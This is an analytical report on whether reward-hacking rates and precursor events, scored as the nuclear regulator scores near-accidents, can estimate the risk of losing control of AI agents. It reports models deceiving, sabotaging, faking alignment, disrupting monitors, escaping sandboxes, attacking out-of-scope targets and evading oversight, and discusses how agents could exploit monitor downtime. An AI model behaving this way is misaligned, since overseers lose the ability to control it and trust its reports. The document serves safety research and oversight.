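The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic taught models to cheat. In 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that learning to cheat also led the model to deceive and sabotage. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model cooperated with hackers and tried to disrupt monitoring.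 In 50% of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, the model pretended to be better aligned than it was.

Those behaviours are much closer to the later links than a tampered test is. Disrupting a monitor, for instance, would help an AI resist shutdown. Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic trained to reward hack, was the only model to attack the simulated Hugging Face, which also suggests a connection between reward hacking and the later links. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its production models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox, but it hasn't confirmed this. It also cautioned that reward hacking was not a confirmed cause of the real incidents, or necessarily the only one (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*).

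### The same cheating with different consequences

The 2025 experiments also contain the best evidence against using the rate as a surrogate. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment mostly did not appear. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and thezvi argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that it works because the model no longer learns to associate hacking with being bad. Strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely in models that learned to hack anyway.

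This fails Prentice's fourth condition. Two models could cheat equally often but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on how their developers had described the cheating during training, so the reward-hacking rate alone isn't enough to tell which model is more dangerous.

When a developer makes a model better behaved, reward hacking and the later links can also change by different amounts or in opposite directions. In OpenAI's rerun of Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra got fewer flags for reward hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials, which is arguably closer to resource acquisition. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the reward-hacking rate on impossible coding problems fell from 45% to 37.5%, according to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card in *Reward Hacking*. Over the same period, failures on a test of destructive actions in production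 systems fell from 8.2% to 0.8%, according to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. The first rate fell by a sixth and the second by about nine-tenths, so the size of one drop would not have predicted the size of the other.

A worse possibility is that training removes only the cheating that developers can see. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so obvious, because more serious ones would probably have been noticed too. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. This closely parallels CAST, where doctors also saw a symptom go away and took it as good news.

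Astra shows why this is hard to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor, because it is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra is hiding a broader plan, and most of its evidence on evading monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade them. In simulated hacking challenges run by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, or took similar out-of-scope action, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. It did so in two of 500 runs when the rules more explicitly ruled it out. So Astra, despite having fewer reward-hacking flags than Sol, still overstepped fairly often when its limits were unclear.

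### Cheating without a lasting aim

An AI can tamper with a test to get the score without having any goal beyond the current task. An AI that kept itself running for months against active opposition would need a goal that outlasted any single task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and OpenAI's monitor detected no broader misaligned plan in 54,218 tasks with either model.

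This objection is strong for some links and weaker for others. Taking resources can help with an ordinary task, as the test cryptocurrency case showed. An agent partway through a job might also resist being switched off simply because it couldn't finish otherwise. But an agent could probably complete few office tasks by stealing its own weights, and it would seem to have even less reason to keep copying itself once the task was done.

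Reward hacking might still turn into something more lasting. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. Such a model may seek approval for its own sake or to protect another aim, for example by avoiding changes to its training. A model of the second kind would stop cheating once cheating counted against it, so its low reward-hacking rate would result from the aim that worries developers.

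### What the rate can and cannot anchor

Uplift trials also rely on stand-ins. The volunteers in the laboratory trial grew a harmless virus, and forecasters had to judge whether that skill would carry over to a dangerous one. But growing a harmless virus is at least the same kind of work as growing a dangerous one. Tampering with a test has much less in common with smuggling a huge file out of a guarded data centre, since the two differ in both the skill required and the motive.

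Reward-hacking rates from real use also lack a control arm and random assignment. Their one advantage is that they measure propensity, which no uplift trial is designed to measure, because the models are doing real work and nobody has told them to hack.

Reward hacking is almost a direct example of the first link, since an agent that tampers with a test it was told to leave alone has already acted outside its limits. OpenAI's 0.063% is a usable starting estimate of how often Astra does something seriously objectionable in one turn of coding work by OpenAI's staff, which would be about 630 cases in a million turns. The estimate depends on a monitor's judgement and on simulated tools, and an agent working for hours would have many more chances to overstep.

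The rate of reward hacking in real use is some evidence that agents will take the resources they need to finish a task. It is mainly a reason to look more closely at self-exfiltration, replication and resistance to a determined shutdown. A high rate shows that training has failed to make a model respect limits, so we can't assume it will respect the important ones. A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may be honest, but it may also have been trained well on that particular test or have detected that it was being watched.

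Written tests in biology were a surrogate of this kind, and they led forecasters to expect novices with AI to do far better than they did in the laboratory trial.

### A test that could prove the argument wrong

If reward hacking reflects a general willingness to cross limits, models that hack more should also commit more out-of-scope acts of other kinds. Researchers could test this by measuring each model's reward-hacking rate before release, then counting its out-of-scope acts in later use, on tasks with no score to cheat for. If the hacking rate didn't predict those acts, that would seriously weaken the argument, since a measure that can't predict the first link is unlikely to predict the fourth or fifth.

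Anthropic ran both the sandbox tasks and the hacking exercises on the same eight production models, which allows a rough first test of whether reward hacking predicts the later links. The sandbox tasks are only an indirect measure of reward hacking, but a close one, because the agent completes its task by a forbidden method.

| Model | Tried to leave the sandbox | Committed a severely harmful act |
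|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

To see whether the two tests agree, rank the models from 1 to 8 on each, take the difference between each model's two ranks (d), and add up the squares of the differences, which here come to 84. Spearman's rank correlation is then:

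1 − (6 × Σd²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 84) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0

A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that a model's rank on one test doesn't help predict its rank on the other. Mythos 5 did badly on both tests, but Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox and still had the third-worst result for severe harm.

This result is only a warning, because with eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7. All eight come from one developer, and Anthropic cautions that their exact order depends on how its automated auditor works. Still, if two tests of whether models cross limits can disagree this much when they come from the same company, one reward-hacking score seems unlikely to predict behaviour across the whole chain.

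A proper study would need more models. If 16 independent models also showed a correlation of zero, the confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.5, which would rule out a strong relationship. Models from the same developer aren't independent, so a study that included them would need more than 16.

The comparison would also have to account for the models' skill. In *BAITBENCH*, more than half of Kimi K2.5's runs produced no experimental results, and excluding those runs raised its reward-hacking rate from 20.8% to 46.8%. A weak model may be unable to find the shortcut or carry out a serious break-in. Across weak and strong models, the rates of reward hacking and serious break-ins could therefore rise together because of skill rather than willingness to cross limits.

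Even a strong correlation would satisfy only Prentice's third condition. To test the fourth, a developer could copy a half-trained model and reduce reward hacking differently in each copy, repairing the flawed training tasks for one and penalising the cheating that monitors catch for the other. If both copies ended up with the same reward-hacking rate but one committed more out-of-scope acts, the rate would not capture the full effect of the training method on those acts.

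## Can precursor events stand in for a disaster that has never happened?

Nobody can safely run a full test of the last steps in a loss-of-control scenario. In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown script in a sandbox, but to show lasting resistance to shutdown, people would have to try seriously and repeatedly to remove an AI and still fail, which would itself be the disaster. Irreversible loss of human control is even harder to check, because nobody could confirm it until every attempt at recovery had failed.

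Nuclear engineers have a similar problem because they can't melt a reactor core to learn how likely a meltdown is, and real meltdowns are too rare to give a reliable estimate. They therefore study precursors, which are events that complete part of an accident sequence without leading to the accident.

### How the nuclear regulator scores a near-accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme mainly aimed to estimate the combined risk from all US reactors.

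The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators must report certain faults and emergency shutdowns, and a first screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the rest, an analyst adjusts a computer model of the plant, which contains the probability that each pump, valve or operator action fails, to match what went wrong. The analyst then calculates the probability that everything else needed for core damage would have gone wrong too.

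If the event disturbed the reactor, for example by cutting off its outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that disturbance. If equipment was broken but no disturbance occurred, the score is how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in a thousand.

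The scores are very uneven. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, a year with 165 reports. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 made up about 65% of the total risk, so a count of incidents is a poor measure of danger. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI, but knowing how close the worst two came to something serious would be more useful.

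### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In February 2002, an inspection at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. One nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years, and boric acid in the water had eaten a cavity through the lid's structural steel. Over about 16.5 square inches, only the stainless steel lining was left to hold back the reactor's pressure, but it held and there was no accident.

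Later that year the operator found two more faults. After a big leak, the emergency system collects the spilled water in a sump and pumps it back over the core. Loose paint and debris could have clogged the sump's screen, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. All three faults had existed together for at least a year.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates how likely that year was to end in core damage. Its main path has three steps:

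- a large leak occurs: 0.000003 per hour × 8,760 hours = 0.026
- the sump clogs: 0.2
- the pumps can't cope with the reduced flow: 0.8

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0042

Adding the other paths and subtracting the plant's normal risk gives about 0.006, or 1 in 170. The plant's risk that year was roughly 100 times its normal level.

Scored separately, the lid gets about 0.0006, the sump about 0.000001 and the pumps about 0.000003. The three faults together score ten times the sum of those numbers, because a leak is far more dangerous when the equipment for dealing with leaks is also broken.

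Although the event was real, much of the calculation relied on judgement. The leak rate came from a simulation of how the cracks and cavity might have grown, which used experts' estimates of the cavity's size a year earlier. The NRC's standard models had used a sump figure of 0.00005 for every plant of this type. Newer research put it at 0.01 to 0.1 for a large leak from the lid, even without Davis-Besse's loose paint. The old figure was too low by a factor of 200 to 2,000, and nobody had noticed because no accident had ever tested the sump. When the NRC varied its assumptions within reason, the overall result ranged from about 0.002 to 0.03.

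### Do the scores match what happened?

The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough check of precursor scores against actual accidents. The scores of the 28 events between June 1973 and January 1979 add up to about 0.9, which implies roughly one core-damage accident by early 1979. One happened that March, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list because the core was damaged. The scores of the 21 significant precursors since then add up to about 0.1, and no US power reactor has suffered core damage in that time.

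This is encouraging but weak evidence. One accident is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, and the NRC did the scoring after the accident. Two events, a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco (0.3) and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry (0.4), also make up three-quarters of the early total. Even so, nobody has been able to check an estimate of AI risk this way.

An event with a low score can still be important. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an event the NRC later scored at about one in a thousand. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where nobody had passed the lesson from Davis-Besse on to the operators.

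### Near misses in the air

In late 1974, a United Airlines crew misread the approach to Washington and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning those of other airlines. About six weeks later, in December, a TWA airliner on the same approach hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses. NASA removes the names before it shares anything. The aviation regulator generally doesn't fine or suspend people for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. The people who know most about a near miss are often those who caused it, so they need a reason to report it.

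Investigators then look for causes at several levels. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes one widely used scheme that starts with the unsafe act, such as a pilot's error, and moves on to the conditions that made the act more likely, then the supervision, and finally the organisation.

Voluntary reports can't show how often near misses happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported. They are better for finding a hazard than for estimating its probability, which the NRC specializes in.

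### How well does the method carry over to AI?

Precursor analysis should work best where a step has occurred many times and the things that stop it change little. One promising case is the AISI incident in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The attack could succeed only if the project's maintainer accepted the code, and an analyst could make a first estimate of that chance from records of how often maintainers accept code from strangers.

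The Hugging Face attack would be much harder to score. For it to end in lasting resistance to shutdown, the agents would also have needed to get a capable model running on outside machines, keep it hidden and survive a determined attempt to remove it. Suppose specialists can only say that each of these three steps had a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. Multiplying them gives a probability between one in a billion and one in a thousand. On the NRC's scale, the lower figure is a thousand times too small to count as a precursor, while the higher one would make the attack a significant precursor. These figures differ by a factor of a million, whereas the reasonable estimates for Davis-Besse differed by a factor of about 15.

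The NRC can narrow its range of estimates because it has a model of each plant and decades of failure records for pumps and valves. AI companies have published nothing comparable about their safeguards. Penetration tests and replication experiments could provide some of the missing numbers, but not the chance that an AI would survive a determined attempt to remove it.

Reactor parts also don't try to defeat the safeguards. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of the programme, so even in nuclear power the method hasn't been tested against an opponent. At Davis-Besse, the lid's corrosion was not timed to coincide with the sump's vulnerability. If an AI company's monitor is down 1% of the time, a random fault has a 1% chance of occurring while it is down, but an agent that can tell when the monitor is down can wait until then to act.

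Agents can learn from each other's failures, too. At OpenAI, later agents used material that earlier ones had left behind to get back into the package service, so a second attempt doesn't have the same probability of success as the first.

Another problem is that the models change quickly. Claude Mythos 5.1 followed Mythos 5 by about three months and did severe harm far less often in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises. A score based on the older model would be about 2.5 times too high for the newer one, and the next upgrade could make the score too low instead. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade can also open a sudden gap in a company's safeguards, because the company tunes its monitors to the model it has.

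### When one cause breaks several links

Suppose that two links each have a 10% chance of succeeding. If they are independent, the chance that both succeed is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If the same cause is behind both, the second link always succeeds when the first does:

0.1 × 1 = 0.1

The individual chances are the same in both cases, but the joint chance is ten times as high in the second. One link could also make the other less likely, which would push the joint chance below 0.01. An analyst who doesn't know how the links are connected can say only that the joint chance is between 0 and 0.1.

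Engineers often use a compromise called the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of failures comes from causes that disable every safeguard at once. The table applies it to safeguards that each fail 10% of the time.

| Number of safeguards | Chance all fail if independent | If a tenth of failures share a cause | If all failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
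| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

If even a tenth of failures share a cause, the total risk can't fall below 0.01, however many safeguards a company adds. Once it has two safeguards, removing the shared cause would reduce the risk more than adding a third.

Nuclear analysts account for shared causes of failure even in simple machines. In the NRC's Davis-Besse model, a cooling fan in a pump room has a 0.002 chance of being unavailable. If two fans failed independently, the chance of both being unavailable would be 0.000004. The model's probability of a shared cause stopping the fans is 0.00016, 40 times higher.

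Safeguards at AI companies probably have more shared causes of failure than that. Carlucci and colleagues observe that the same policies set an agent's instructions, the limits of its sandbox, the rules for reviewing its code and the thresholds for alarms. Under pressure to work faster, staff may grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything and not add reviewers as the amount of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards.

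The model can be a shared cause of failure. If a company uses one model as both the agent and the agent's monitor, the same bad reasoning may get past both. The concern is more than theoretical, since Mythos 5's reasoning would have got past one of Anthropic's other monitors.

### The argument that chains are the wrong unit

Some safety engineers think adjusting the probabilities doesn't address the main problem, which is that a sequence of failures is the wrong model of an accident. In their view, accidents come from interactions between parts that may all be working as designed. The best-known method based on this view is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to AI. The paper treats safety as a control problem, in which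 people and machines have to keep a system within certain limits and an accident can follow when they fail to.

An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. For each command, the analyst works out when giving it, omitting it or giving it at the wrong time would be dangerous, and then how that could happen.

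In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied this to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. They identified eight hazards, including safeguards that no longer match the deployed model's abilities. One dangerous command in that situation is a late order to stop the agent. This can happen without anything breaking, because the decision procedure may be too slow or the warning may be waiting in a queue.

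OpenAI's experience that summer was close to this, since the alarm worked in June but staff let the run continue. A search for broken components would have found no fault in the alarm.

Carlucci and colleagues also examined the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They found a named role with the power to expand an AI's deployment, but none with the power to cut it back. The public documents didn't identify who was responsible for incident reports. The researchers caution that someone inside the companies may hold these duties. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it ends, so a warning may arrive when the agent's code is already in use.

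The main objection to STPA is that it identifies hazards but doesn't estimate their probabilities. A company that finds 50 weaknesses and can fix five this month needs a way to rank them. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank hazards, because they think estimates based on public information would seem more reliable than they are. They add that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards, and they haven't confirmed that the hazards they found occur in a real company. Barrett and colleagues' version so far covers only simple control systems and leaves out groups of agents, which were central to the Hugging Face attack.

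Davis-Besse suggests that the two approaches could complement each other. The NRC's event chain included an interaction that multiplied the risk by ten, but only because inspectors had already found all three faults. STPA could help people think of such combinations before they occur, and analysts could then use precursor analysis to estimate the risk from those that do occur.

### Warning levels

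Another option is to give up on probabilities and use a scale of alarm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows one from intelligence agencies, which track signs of a coming attack. It names seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised resource acquisition, and sets six levels:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
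| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and there is harm on a large scale |

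This scale is easier for a minister to use than a probability of 0.00016. But the Hugging Face attack doesn't fit it well, because the scale is based on where an event happens and the attack started in a test and then reached a real company. The test setting suggests level 1. But the agents also misled the automated scorer, gained access that nobody had granted and coordinated with each other outside human control, which arguably meets enough indicators for level 4.

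The levels also don't measure how likely each one is to lead to the next. The world could stay at level 3 for decades or pass through it in a week.

### The records that are missing

To score AI incidents as the NRC scores reactor faults, analysts would need records that companies rarely publish. Bouke proposes a minimum standard with one entry for every attempt an agent makes, including whether the attempt took effect and whether the agent tried to stop. Bouke also wants incident reports to give the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure. The table compares the most important records with current reporting rules.

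| Record | Why analysts need it | Do the rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| All runs with the same opportunity, including uneventful ones | To calculate how often something goes wrong | No |
| Blocked attempts | To separate how often agents try from how often they succeed | Only in the EU, as near misses connected with a serious incident |
| Safe stops | To know how often a run ends harmlessly | No |
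| Whether the task was possible within the rules | To tell whether an impossible task contributed | Possibly in the EU, as part of the analysis of causes |

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights qualifies if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can qualify even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

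A faster report is useful in an emergency, but most precursors would never reach these thresholds. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, so the NRC would have had no report of it to analyse if it had required reports only after an injury.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to what analysts need. Companies that sign it must describe the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its causes. They must report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including a model exfiltrating itself, within five days. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025, when the Code was still a draft, that the EU had not explained how to analyse the causes or what information to use. They recommend that companies keep logs of an agent's activity, details of its tools and system documentation, and give investigators access on request. Voluntary databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material such as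 an agent's written reasoning.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine, according to Bouke. Such reports would help analysts find the causes of incidents, but to estimate how often incidents happen, they would also need records of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, could count blocked attempts and safe stops that no law requires the company to report. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Whether any counts become public will depend on what the assessors choose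 to study and what their agreements cover.

If an agent hides some of its attempts, even complete logs will make both its attempt rate and its escape rate look too low. Reactor operators sometimes miss faults too, but a reactor doesn't deliberately hide them.

Companies also have a fair objection to publishing everything, since details of how a monitor works could help someone evade it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full operational data to an auditor under confidentiality. The data they list include the time between an alarm and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to an agent's permissions.

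The nuclear programme also has NRC analysts, rather than plant operators, score events. The NRC's commissioners have insisted that this scoring stay independent of licensing. The operator gets 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis. In AI, the company whose model caused an incident still usually writes the main account of it.
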